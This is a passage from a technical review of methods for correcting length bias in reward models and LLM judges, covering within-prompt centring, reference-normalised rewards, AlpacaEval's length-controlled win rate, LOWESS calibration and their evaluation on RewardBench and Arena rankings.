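The sums run over all answers to all prompts. The corrected score is r − k_within × L. Subtracting k_within × (L − L̄) instead would not change the comparison between answers to the same prompt, because it shifts all their scores by the same amount. In the example, the slope is 0.001 and all answers to the same prompt have the same corrected score, as the last column of the table shows.

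Centring gives the same slope as regressing score on length with a separate constant for every prompt. This follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which states that a variable's least-squares coefficient depends only on the part of that variable that the other variables cannot predict. The prompt constants can predict only each prompt's average length, so the slope depends only on deviations from that average. The pooled fit omits these constants, so its length coefficient absorbs their effect, which is called omitted-variable bias.

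Lamparth and colleagues recommend the centred version because it is unaffected by any constant that a reward model adds to all the scores for a prompt. They also suggest computing both slopes. If the pooled slope is large and the centred one is small, the link between score and length comes mostly from differences between prompts, which a policy cannot exploit because it does not choose its prompts.

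The method needs at least two answers of different lengths for each prompt. A prompt with one answer contributes nothing to the slope, and a prompt whose answers have nearly the same length contributes very little. The overall slope is an average of the slopes for individual prompts, each weighted by that prompt's Σ (L − L̄)². With the same number of answers, a prompt whose answers vary by 500 tokens counts 25 times as much as one whose answers vary by 100. If the effect of length differs between kinds of prompt, the overall slope mostly reflects the prompts whose answers vary most in length.

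Centring is harder to combine with a nonlinear length curve. Running LOWESS on the deviations estimates the bonus for being longer than usual for the prompt, which is a different quantity from b(L). The estimated bonus for 100 extra tokens is the same whether the usual answer has 200 tokens or 2,000. To estimate b(L) itself, one can write it as a weighted sum of simple functions, such as L, L² and L³ or the pieces of a spline, then centre each function within prompts and fit all the coefficients together. The formula for several features in the previous section applies unchanged to the centred values.

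Centring does not separate length from real quality. Where a program can check answers, one can also fit the trend separately for correct and incorrect answers.

### Comparing with reference responses

When a language model has written only one answer to each prompt, there are no other answers to centre it against, but another model's answers can supply the comparison. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, used this approach to evaluate language models they had trained on scores from ArmoRM. ArmoRM has a built-in verbosity correction based on UltraFeedback responses, and they found that its length bias returned on chats that differed from those responses.

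For their length-controlled reward, a reference model, here the model before training, first generates several responses to each prompt. For prompt x, let μ_R and σ_R be the mean and standard deviation of these responses' scores, and μ_L and σ_L those of their lengths. The method then has three steps.

1. **Standardise.** For each answer from the trained model, compute R_norm = (R − μ_R) / σ_R and L_norm = (L − μ_L) / σ_L.
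2. **Fit a line.** Over all the trained model's answers in the evaluation set, fit R_norm = k × L_norm + b.
3. **Subtract and convert back.** The length-controlled reward is R_LC = R − k × σ_R × (L − μ_L) / σ_L.

Suppose the reference responses to a prompt average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and their scores average 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A trained model's answer scores 3.5 and has 300 tokens, which is two standard deviations above the mean length. If k is 0.5, the correction subtracts 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 points, or 0.002 per extra token, and leaves 3.3. On a prompt where reference lengths have a standard deviation of 250 tokens and scores vary as before, the rate is 0.0004 points per extra token. The penalty per token therefore depends on how much answer lengths normally vary for the prompt, which centring alone does not account for.

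The intercept b is the predicted standardised score of an answer the same length as the average reference response, and it equals the average of R_norm − k × L_norm over the evaluation set. A model that has only learned to write longer answers will tend to have a large k and a small b.

In one set of results, two models trained with DPO had almost identical average rewards on test prompts (0.1903 and 0.1904, up from 0.1519 before training), but their length-controlled rewards were 0.1780 and 0.1903. By this measure, length accounted for about a third of the first model's improvement and almost none of the second's. Matrenok and colleagues also used the measure to choose between saved versions of a model. They kept the versions whose ordinary reward was statistically close to the best, narrowed these to the ones with nearly the best length-controlled reward, and chose the remaining version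 with the highest ordinary reward.

According to the paper, the corrected reward has zero linear correlation with length by construction. This holds for the standardised scores and lengths used in the fit. On their original scale, the corrected scores can still correlate with length across prompts, but this doesn't matter because scores are compared only within the same prompt.

The method needs a reference model that can answer every prompt several times. Dividing by σ_L exaggerates length differences when reference lengths barely vary, as with a yes-or-no question, because a few extra words then amount to many standard deviations. Because k comes from the outputs of one trained model, the same answer can get different corrected scores depending on which model wrote it. This is acceptable in an evaluation, but a training reward built this way would need a new k whenever the policy's behaviour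 changed. Matrenok and colleagues trained on ordinary rewards.

### Regressing the margin on the length difference

A single baseline answer per prompt is enough if the regression uses margins instead of scores, because any constant shared by all the scores for a prompt cancels in a margin. If the baseline in the two-prompt example is the middle answer to each prompt, the other answers differ from it by −100 and +100 tokens and by −0.1 and +0.1 points, which gives the correct slope of 0.001.

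This approach also works for a judge that only compares answers, and Huang and colleagues used it for GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval. If p is the probability that GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the baseline's, their procedure amounts to

m = log(p / (1 − p)), and calibrated m = m − m̂(L − L_baseline),

where m̂ is a LOWESS fit of the margins m against the difference in length. A probability of 0.9 becomes a margin of 2.2, and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Near-certain judgments therefore produce very large margins, so the robustness weights in LOWESS are useful here.

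The fitted value at zero length difference, m̂(0), is the average lead of the evaluated models over the baseline when both answers are equally long, so it reflects quality rather than length bias. Subtracting it from every margin shifts all the models equally, which preserves the order of their average margins but pulls win rates towards 50%. To keep win rates meaningful, one would subtract m̂(L − L_baseline) − m̂(0).

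Using margins removes differences between prompts but not differences between language models. If the better models on a leaderboard also write longer answers, a curve fitted to all the models together rises with length partly because those models are better. Subtracting the curve then removes part of the lead that reflects their quality. The algebra is the same as for prompts, with models in place of prompts.

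### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues deal with this by giving each model its own terms in the regression. Their method produces the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the regression predicts the probability of a win as

p = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ).

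The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, ΔL is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ_m is the strength of the length effect for that model. Tanh levels off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96, and anything larger as nearly 1. In the last term, γ_x measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison.

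To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if the two answers were always equally long, and average the predictions over all instructions:

100 × average over x of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, with φ_m = 1, and always writes answers one standard deviation longer. If we ignore the instruction term, it wins σ(0.76) = 68% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

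A joint regression over all models first estimates the instruction difficulties γ_x, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at one. A separate regression for each model then estimates its θ, φ and ψ while holding the difficulties fixed. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the existing results. M models and N instructions require 3M + N parameters. For 128 models and 805 instructions, that is 1,189 parameters, estimated from about 103,000 judgments.

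Because each model has its own regression, the length effect comes from variation among that model's own answers. φ_m is positive if, after allowing for difficulty, the model does better on instructions where its answers are unusually long relative to the baseline's. Someone could exploit this by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that short length coincided with poor quality. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict many wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A weak penalty on large values of φ_m, which pushes the regression to explain losses through the model terms first, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

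The adjustment removes much of the effect of verbosity on honest answers. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its ordinary win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%, but raised its length-controlled win rate only to 51.6%. Asking it to be concise lowered the ordinary rate to 22.9% and the length-controlled rate to 41.9%. Some of the remaining loss may reflect worse answers, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. The length-controlled rate can still be changed deliberately. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length its instructions requested.

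The regression requires a record of which model wrote each answer and which instruction it answers, along with many models' answers to the same instructions to estimate how difficult each instruction is. A leaderboard has all of this, but Huang and colleagues point out that someone correcting a general batch of scores usually does not. The method also produces a win rate for a whole model, whereas best-of-n selection and training need a corrected score for each answer.

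Matching answers by length can replace the regression. AdapAlpaca, proposed in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025), compares each tested answer with a reference answer from the same length interval. This avoids assuming a shape for the length effect but requires reference answers of several lengths for every prompt.

None of these comparisons separates length from real quality either. Arena, which adjusts its leaderboard of human votes for length and formatting, says the same about its own results. It gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better.

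## What is lost when longer answers are better

The subtraction depends on the assumption of Huang and colleagues that the true margin between two responses to the same prompt averages zero, whatever their lengths:

E[r1* − r2* | L1, L2] = 0

The correction assumes that long answers are no better on average than short ones, though a particular long answer can still be better than a particular short one. Huang and colleagues consider this assumption valid for a general set of prompts. It is a strong assumption, because people often write more when they have more to say.

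### What the fitted curve contains

Let q(L) be the average true score of responses with length L. A raw score is the true score plus the length bonus, so the average raw score at length L is

E[r | L] = q(L) + b(L).

Even when the regression fits well, it estimates the sum of the length bias and q(L), the average true quality of responses of length L. Subtracting this sum from a raw score leaves r* − q(L), where r* is the response's true quality. This measures how much better a response is than the average response of the same length. Long and short answers in the batch therefore have the same average calibrated score, even if the long ones are better.

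Suppose short answers have an average true score of 1.0 and long answers 1.5, and the reward model adds a bonus of 0.5 to the long ones. The average raw scores are then 1.0 and 2.0. The regression removes the whole difference of 1.0, although only half of it is bias. As a result, a long answer with a true score of 1.4 ends up 0.2 below a short one with a true score of 1.1.

| | Long answer | Short answer | Margin |
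|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1.4 | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Raw score | 1.9 | 1.1 | +0.8 |
| Calibrated score, γ = 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Calibrated score, γ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

The raw scores exaggerate the long answer's lead, and the full subtraction turns the lead into a loss.

More generally, let B be the difference in bonus between two lengths and Q the difference in average quality. The raw margin is too high by B, and the fully calibrated margin is too low by Q. If both are positive, subtracting the fitted trend brings margins closer to the truth only when more than half of the trend is bias. In the example the two errors are equally large, but raw scores make some long answers win when they should lose, while calibrated scores do the same for some short answers.

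Q can also be negative. In an example from Huang and colleagues, every prompt includes a request to be as concise as possible, so shorter answers are better. (They write that the true reward is then "positively correlated" with length, but they must mean negatively.) If B is 0.5 and Q is −0.5, the fitted curve is flat and the subtraction removes none of the bias, so a flat curve doesn't prove that a reward model is unbiased.

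### Why scores alone cannot separate quality from bias

Adding any function of length h(L) to every true score and subtracting it from the length bonus leaves the raw scores unchanged. In the example, a reward model with a bonus of 0.5 produces the same scores as an unbiased model would if the long answers were one point better, or as a model with a bonus of 1.0 would if they were no better. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the total length effect but no information about how much of it is bias. Centring within prompts does not help either, since the same substitution works among answers to a single prompt.

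The zero-margin assumption is that quality doesn't change with length. This can't be tested from the scores and lengths alone.

The comparisons used to train the reward model cannot show how much of length's contribution to the score is deserved either. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions fit the same preference data, so a feature with no real value can look the same as one that matters. They call a feature spurious only if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. By this definition, length may not be spurious where longer answers are more complete, even if the reward model also rewards padding. Lamparth and colleagues say that removing only the undeserved part of length's contribution requires interventions, trusted quality labels or an assumption about what stays the same across datasets.

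### Evidence that some of the length is wanted

Human votes favour longer answers even after an adjustment for which model wrote them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the adjustment that the research group LMSYS made to the Arena leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena. The method adds style features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

p(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + Σ coefficient × style difference)

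LMSYS measured the difference in length between two answers as (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), then normalised it. Dividing by the sum makes the difference between 20 and 40 tokens large and the difference between 500 and 520 small. The coefficient on length was 0.249, while those on lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If normalising means scaling the feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore comes from the length of the answers that contain them.

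The coefficient measures what voters chose but not why they chose it. They may have learned more from the longer answers or only been impressed by them. LMSYS planned randomised trials to find out how much of the effect is causal.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* examines why LLM judges prefer longer answers, using GPT-4 as the judge. It divides quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in a response. The researchers measured information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the response is to predict from the instruction, and found that it rose with word count. GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones.

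Making answers longer without adding information did not help. When the researchers repeated an answer three times, the longer version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly. But a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2%. The judge evidently prefers information to length alone, and a correction based on character counts cannot distinguish the two. However, GPT-4's preferences do not always match people's. In one example in the paper, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while the human judge chose the shorter answer.

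The most direct evidence of a cost comes from retraining. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models on human comparisons from WebGPT in four ways. One was ordinary training. Another balanced the preference data by length. A third was ODIN, which discards its separate length score after training. The fourth was their own method, ALBM, which keeps the length score but lets the prompt decide how much it counts:

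r = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

| Training method | Accuracy | Correlation of score and length | Error rate when people chose the longer answer | Error rate when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

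Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the error rate on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and treat them as cases where people want a longer answer, but they sorted the pairs only by whether people chose the longer one. Any method that weakens a preference for length will make more errors on such pairs and fewer on the rest. Overall accuracy is a fairer measure, and it fell by 3.2 points with balancing and 4.3 with ODIN.

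ALBM had the highest accuracy and the correlation with length closest to zero. A reward model can therefore use length where it helps and still have near-zero correlation over all prompts. Bu and colleagues also found that the link between human ratings and length varied among several categories of questions, including cooking and legal advice. ALBM's reliance on length followed this variation more closely than ODIN's did. A single fitted curve cannot adapt to the prompt in this way.

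The loss in accuracy varied across datasets. On Stack, balancing and ODIN lowered accuracy from 60.7% to about 54%. On RM-static, a collection of chatbot dialogues, they lowered it by less than half a percentage point, although a good part of the length correlation remained with both methods. ALBM beat both in every test, but ordinary training was still more accurate on Stack and with the two other base models that Bu and colleagues tried.

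They also trained policies with PPO on the four WebGPT reward models and asked GPT-4o to compare the results with the policy from ordinary training. The policy from length balancing won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, with answers averaging 125 tokens instead of 261. ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%, and ALBM's won 37% and lost 28%. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, which would make the short ones look worse than they are.

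None of these experiments used the fitted subtraction. But balancing and ODIN, like the subtraction at γ = 1, are meant to leave no relationship between score and length. Their loss of accuracy shows that removing this relationship can make predictions of human choices less accurate. If annotators overrate long answers, though, part of that loss is an improvement, because some of the lost accuracy came from reproducing the annotators' bias.

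### Choosing γ

With a calibration constant of γ, the subtraction leaves a margin error of B − γ × (B + Q), so the ideal value is

γ = B / (B + Q).

This gives 1 when quality doesn't depend on length and 0.5 in the example above. If shorter answers are slightly better, say B = 0.5 and Q = −0.1, it gives 1.25, because the fitted trend is smaller than the bias. If B and Q cancel, no value of γ works.

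Huang and colleagues found that results change smoothly with γ, so a slightly wrong value does little harm. But this smoothness doesn't help in finding the right value, because the ratio of bias to quality can't be determined from the scores.

A single γ also works only if quality and length bias grow in the same proportion at every length. Suppose that quality rises by 0.5 and the bias by 0.1 between 100 and 500 characters, and that from 500 to 2,000 characters the bias rises by another 0.4 while quality stays flat. The ideal γ is about 0.17 over the first range and 1 over the second. Any value in between will remove too much from short answers that add useful content and too little from long ones that add none.

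Human choices can supply a value for γ. Given a set of pairs that people have judged, one can fit

log-odds that people prefer response 1 = a × (r1 − r2) − d × (m(L1) − m(L2)),

where m is the fitted length curve, and set γ = d / a. If a is 0.8 and d is 0.4, γ is 0.5. Dividing by a makes the result independent of the reward model's scale. The corrected scores then keep as much of the length trend as the human choices support. This needs judged pairs from the kind of prompts on which the scores will be used, but with only two coefficients to estimate, it needs far fewer than retraining would.

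The best γ depends on the pairs being compared. On WebGPT, where people chose the longer answer slightly more often, it should be below 1. On RewardBench, where always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, Huang and colleagues got their largest average gain at γ = 1.4.

Matching human choices also preserves any bias people have. Dubois and colleagues note that the original AlpacaEval left length and style uncontrolled because people showed similar biases. That is reasonable for predicting which answer people will choose, but less so for finding the answer they would choose after checking it carefully.

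### Comparing answers of equal correctness

When answers can be checked, correctness labels can separate at least part of the quality from the bias. Suppose the true scores in the first example came entirely from correctness, with 2.5 points for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If 40% of short answers and 60% of long ones are correct, the average true scores are again 1.0 and 1.5. The raw score rises from 2.5 for short answers to 3.0 for long ones among correct answers, and from 0 to 0.5 among incorrect ones. Fitting within each group therefore gives a length bonus of 0.5, whereas fitting all the answers together gives 1.0. Researchers have used offsets of this kind in reinforcement learning, where a program checks the answers.

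Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, pursued the same idea for process reward models, which score the single steps of a solution. They define length bias as the change in a step's score when its length changes but its meaning and correctness do not. In their notation the corrected score is

P(C, N, L) − P(C*, N*, L),

where C is correctness, N stands for other features such as fluency, and the starred values are neutral reference values. The second term is the score that a step of the same length would get with its content taken away.

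No such step exists, so they approximate the second term with a small language model, the bias estimator. It reads the step after random noise has altered the tokens, which makes the meaning hard to recover, and its training pushes its output b to correlate with length. The final formula is

r_corrected = r × σ(b) − κ × σ(b) − α × length,

where r is the process reward model's score, between 0 and 1, and κ and α are constants chosen by hand. The first two terms equal (r − κ) × σ(b). With κ = 1.1, which worked well for all the main solution-writing models they tested, a larger b always lowers the score. During training, the product r × σ(b) learns to predict correctness labels, such as the 800,000 human judgments of solution steps in the dataset PRM800K, while a penalty discourages r from correlating with length.

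Zheng and colleagues tested the method by having the process reward model choose among 16 solutions to each maths problem. Eight came from a language model, and the other eight were longer copies of these, with each step repeated or reworded at greater length. Of 300 rewritten passages checked by hand, 95.3% kept their meaning. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct. It includes results for RC-LWR, the LOWESS subtraction from Huang and colleagues.

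| Source of solutions | Test set | Original scores | RC-LWR | CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | MATH500 | 44.8 | 39.0 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | GSM-Plus | 71.0 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH500 | 37.0 | 29.6 | 37.2 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM-Plus | 59.5 | 52.7 | 61.4 |
| MuggleMath-13B | MATH500 | 30.4 | 23.5 | 31.4 |
| MuggleMath-13B | GSM-Plus | 59.1 | 50.7 | 60.3 |

CoLD improved accuracy in all six tests and chose shorter solutions. On MATH500 with Llama-3-70B, the chosen solutions were 44% shorter than with the original scores. It also helped with stronger models, raising accuracy on MATH500 from 85.2% to 90.4% for solutions from Qwen3-Next-80B. Training only the bias estimator and leaving the process reward model unchanged gave accuracy of 48.0% on MATH500 and 72.1% on GSM-Plus for Llama-3-70B, so much of the gain does not require retraining that model.

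The plain subtraction lowered accuracy in every test, by 1.4 to 8.4 points. Zheng and colleagues observe that very short steps often leave out necessary reasoning, so lost quality may explain part of the drop. It cannot explain all of it, because in four of the six tests RC-LWR chose longer solutions on average than the original scores did. This suggests that its fitted trend sloped the wrong way, which could happen if harder problems have both longer steps and lower scores.

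CoLD needs correctness labels for training, and such labels are scarce for advice or creative writing. A correctness label also doesn't measure other kinds of quality. Between two correct proofs, the longer one may be easier to follow, but a regression fitted only to correct answers would treat any credit for that clarity as length bias.

### Rewriting answers at different lengths

Another way to hold quality fixed is to change an answer's length deliberately. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, argue that ordinary pairs of responses cannot isolate the effect of length because a longer response usually has different content too. They generate new versions of a response by adding or removing filler, repeating or cutting redundant sentences, and paraphrasing, and use a classifier to check that the meaning is unchanged. If a reward model changes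 its preference in more than half of the comparisons with these versions, they label the pair as length-biased and retrain the model on corrected versions of it.

The same rewrites could be used to estimate how much to subtract for length, without retraining the reward model. The model would score several versions of each answer, and the centred fit from the previous section would group the scores by answer instead of by prompt. Because the content is the same within each group, the slope should reflect only the bonus for length.

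The approach needs a language model to write the versions and a reliable check on their meaning. It also assumes that rewriting leaves quality unchanged, but padding can make an answer worse without changing what it says. A good reward model should then lower the score, which would offset part of the length bonus. The fitted slope would be too small, and the correction would leave some of the bias in place.

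## Agreement with human preferences on benchmarks

Testing whether the subtraction improves a reward model requires evidence beyond scores and lengths. Huang and colleagues compared calibrated scores with pairs of responses in which the better one was already known, and with public rankings of language models. Agreement rose in both cases. But short answers are right unusually often in the pairs they used, some of the rankings already included a length correction, and researchers who repeated the test on other data found smaller gains or none.

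### Accuracy on RewardBench

RewardBench sorts its 2,985 pairs into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, and its final result is the average of its accuracies in the four categories. Huang and colleagues took the published scores of 33 reward models that had beaten chance on the leaderboard by August 2024. They fitted a separate curve to each model's 5,970 scores.

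Correcting scores with LOWESS (RC-LWR) raised the average result across 33 models by 2.93 points, though five models lost accuracy, by about one point at most. Applying a length penalty before RC-LWR raised the average by 3.11 points, the gain Huang and colleagues report in the abstract of their ICLR 2025 paper, and four models lost accuracy. The penalty alone also helped. Strong reward models improved along with mediocre ones, and nine were more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo after the combined correction.

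The 46 models trained with DPO gained less, about 1.6 points on average with RC-LWR. Their scores are noisier, partly because the starting model needed to compute them was not always available. RC-Mean, the window average, also helped most of these models, although Qwen1.5-72B-Chat dropped sharply to 49.9. The length penalty did not help most of them because their scores are so large.

Across the 33 ordinary reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.039 with RC-Mean, 0.023 with RC-LWR, and 0.209 with the penalty. The low correlations with RC-Mean and RC-LWR result from the fit itself and are weak evidence of accuracy.

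Huang and colleagues also counted how many pairs changed winner. The subtraction reverses a pair only if the difference on the length curve is larger than the raw margin and has the same sign. If the curve rises by 0.1 between the two lengths, the longer response loses its win only if it led by less than 0.1. A rise of 2 can reverse many more wins. The subtraction therefore reversed many pairs for reward models with a strong length preference, in either direction, and few for models with a weak one. The fixed penalty did not follow this pattern, and it reversed no pairs for some models with a strong preference for long responses.

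This property is useful because a method that barely changes an unbiased reward model is safer to apply without first checking it for bias. Accuracy would not have revealed this. A gain of three points on 2,985 pairs is a net gain of about 90 pairs, which could come from 90 reversals, all correct, or from 300 correct reversals and 210 new mistakes. The number of reversals shows how strongly the method acts, but not whether the reversals were right for the right reason.

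### Short answers are usually right in RewardBench

Always picking the shorter response would get 60% of RewardBench right, and about 90% of its Chat Hard category. Since the four categories count equally, a reward model that gained 12 points on Chat Hard and nothing elsewhere would gain 3 points overall, equal to the average gain that Huang and colleagues report.

A push towards brevity can therefore raise accuracy even if the reward model has no length bias, because it uses information about how the test was put together. Suppose a reward model scores the longer response 0.3 higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that response has a 57% chance of being better. If we also know that the shorter response is right in 60% of pairs, and length and score are otherwise independent, we subtract log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 from the longer response's lead. The lead becomes −0.11 and the chance falls to 47%,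 so the shorter response is now more likely to be better. On Chat Hard, the shorter response is right in 90% of pairs, so a longer response needs a lead of more than log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 to be the more likely choice.

RC-LWR fits its curve to the scores, not the answer key, so it does not use this base rate directly. But when a reward model's scores rise with length, removing the bias and exploiting the base rate both lower the scores of long responses relative to short ones, and accuracy on RewardBench cannot distinguish the two.

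The best calibration constant on RewardBench, γ = 1.4, is consistent with this. It subtracts the fitted trend plus another 40% of it. At γ = 1 the scores are uncorrelated with length, but on pairs where shorter responses tend to be better, ideal scores would fall slightly as length rises. Under the formula from the previous section, γ = B / (B + Q), a value of 1.4 means that the bias B is 1.4 times the fitted trend and the quality difference Q is −0.4 times the trend. The optimum is therefore compatible with a correction that works as intended, but equally compatible with a benchmark on which any extra length penalty improves results, up to a point. Either way, the value 1.4 is specific to RewardBench and should not be used for other data.

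Huang and colleagues point out that the most biased reward models gained most. The rank correlation between a model's length preference and its gain was 0.47 on the whole benchmark and 0.76 on Chat Hard. This too would happen under both explanations, since a steeper curve of reward against length makes the correction favour short responses more strongly, and those are usually right. The rank correlation between length preference and accuracy before correction on Chat Hard was only −0.28, which suggests that length bias accounted for a modest part of the difference between good and bad reward models there.

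RewardBench is also an indirect measure of human preference. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) observe in *RM-Bench* that benchmarks built from existing preference data often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by recognising the strong model's style.

### Ranking 184 language models

The second experiment measures agreement with human judgment more directly. Huang and colleagues used reward models to score the AlpacaEval answers of 184 language models, then ranked the language models by their win rates against the baseline. They compared these rankings with those from Arena users' votes and from AlpacaEval 2, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order.

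The experiments used eight of the ten best reward models on RewardBench in August 2024, chosen because they scored badly on two checks for length bias. They excluded the other two, InternLM2-20B-Reward and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which did well on the checks. One check had only 17 examples, though it agreed closely with the other (a rank correlation of −0.88 across the ten models, where a negative value means agreement). The results therefore apply to reward models with a clear length bias.

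RC-Mean and RC-LWR improved the rankings overall. They did about as well as the length-controlled regression from AlpacaEval 2, which Huang and colleagues also applied to the reward models' outputs, even though only that regression uses information about which model wrote each answer. After calibration, GRM-llama3-8B-distill, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.975 with Arena's February 2024 votes. Another reward model, FsfairX, reached 0.951 with the larger set of votes from August. The fixed penalty also usually helped, but it made the ranking from InternLM2-7B worse.

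For comparison, Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between Arena and the original AlpacaEval, and 0.98 after adding the length control. A small open reward model corrected with a fitted curve can thus rank chatbots about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. Applying RC-LWR to GPT-4's uncorrected judgments also brought their correlation with Arena to roughly that of AlpacaEval 2.

Agreement with Arena's ranking is the paper's best evidence for its method. Arena's ordinary ranking comes from human votes with no adjustment for length, and its users somewhat prefer long answers. If the subtraction had mostly removed length that people want, agreement with their votes should have dropped.

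This evidence has limits. The models on the leaderboard range from GPT-4 Turbo to Alpaca-7B, which won 2.6% of its comparisons, so almost any sensible judge will put most of them in the right order. That is why the correlation with Arena was already 0.94 before the length correction. Dubois and colleagues had only 38 models in common with Arena, and the p-value for the improvement to 0.98 was 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

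The gain may also depend on which models on the leaderboard wrote short answers. In early 2024, commercial models tended to write shorter answers than open ones, and they did well with Arena's voters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for the baseline, and the length control moved it up 20 places. Any correction that favors short answers will help these commercial models. The size of the correction still matters, as the failures of the fixed penalty show, but a leaderboard whose best models also wrote the longest answers would be a harder test.

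Arena votes are also an imperfect measure of answer quality. Dubois and colleagues call them a "silver standard" because internet users may judge answers by superficial features and miss factual errors.

### Gameability

A chatbot's ranking should not depend much on whether it was told to be brief. Gameability is the standard deviation of a model's win rates for normal, detailed and concise answers, divided by their mean. In the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo, the ordinary win rates have a standard deviation of 17 points and a mean of 46, so gameability is 38%. With length-controlled win rates, it is 9%.

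Huang and colleagues averaged this measure over five language models. The table has three of their eight reward models.

| Reward model | Length penalty | Length-controlled regression | RC-Mean | RC-LWR | Penalty and RC-LWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 13.6% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 9.0% | 25.6% |
| FsfairX | 20.2% | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 37.8% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

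With RC-LWR, gameability was between 9.0% and 11.8% for all eight reward models, lower than with the length-controlled regression in every case. It is also close to the figure for AlpacaEval 2 itself. (Huang and colleagues give 11.05% for the original AlpacaEval and 27.9% for AlpacaEval 2, but they must have swapped the two. Dubois and colleagues measured a fall from 25% to 10% when they introduced the length control.)

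Since LOWESS should remove any penalty applied before it, the last two columns should be identical. They are for Eurus, whose scores are much larger than the penalty, but for InternLM2-7B the combination is nearly three times as gameable as RC-LWR alone. Some of the penalty must have stayed in the scores, at least in this experiment, and made the reward model favour short answers. The paper's main RewardBench result comes from the combination, but these results are a good reason to use RC-LWR alone.

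Low gameability is a weak test on its own, because a judge that gave every model 50% regardless of the model's output would have a gameability of zero. The gameability figures are informative here because the rankings also agreed better with human votes.

### One length correction as the yardstick for another

Agreement with AlpacaEval 2 is weaker evidence than agreement with Arena, because AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge and already corrects its win rates for length. Calibrated reward models agree better with AlpacaEval 2 (FsfairX reached 0.975) partly because similar corrections were applied to both. The same is true of Arena's length-adjusted ranking, which usually matched the calibrated scores better than Arena's ordinary ranking did.

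The length-controlled win rate also changes when a model is asked for shorter or longer answers. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, Claude 2.1's rate was 18.2% when it was asked to be concise, 25.3% with no instruction about length, and 30.3% when it was asked for detail. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in quality, but the rate doesn't measure quality independently of length.

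The scores of 23% and 29% in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* both belong to a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey length limits. At the best requested length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model, and better than the original Llama. The six-point difference is large for this leaderboard. When Dubois and colleagues published the method, about the same gap separated the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (30.2%) from Qwen1.5-72B-Chat (36.6%).

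*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a regression needs both short and long answers from a model to estimate how length affects its win rate. If all the model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, its estimated win rate at equal length is an extrapolation, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The researchers suspected that this problem had distorted their result for a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average.

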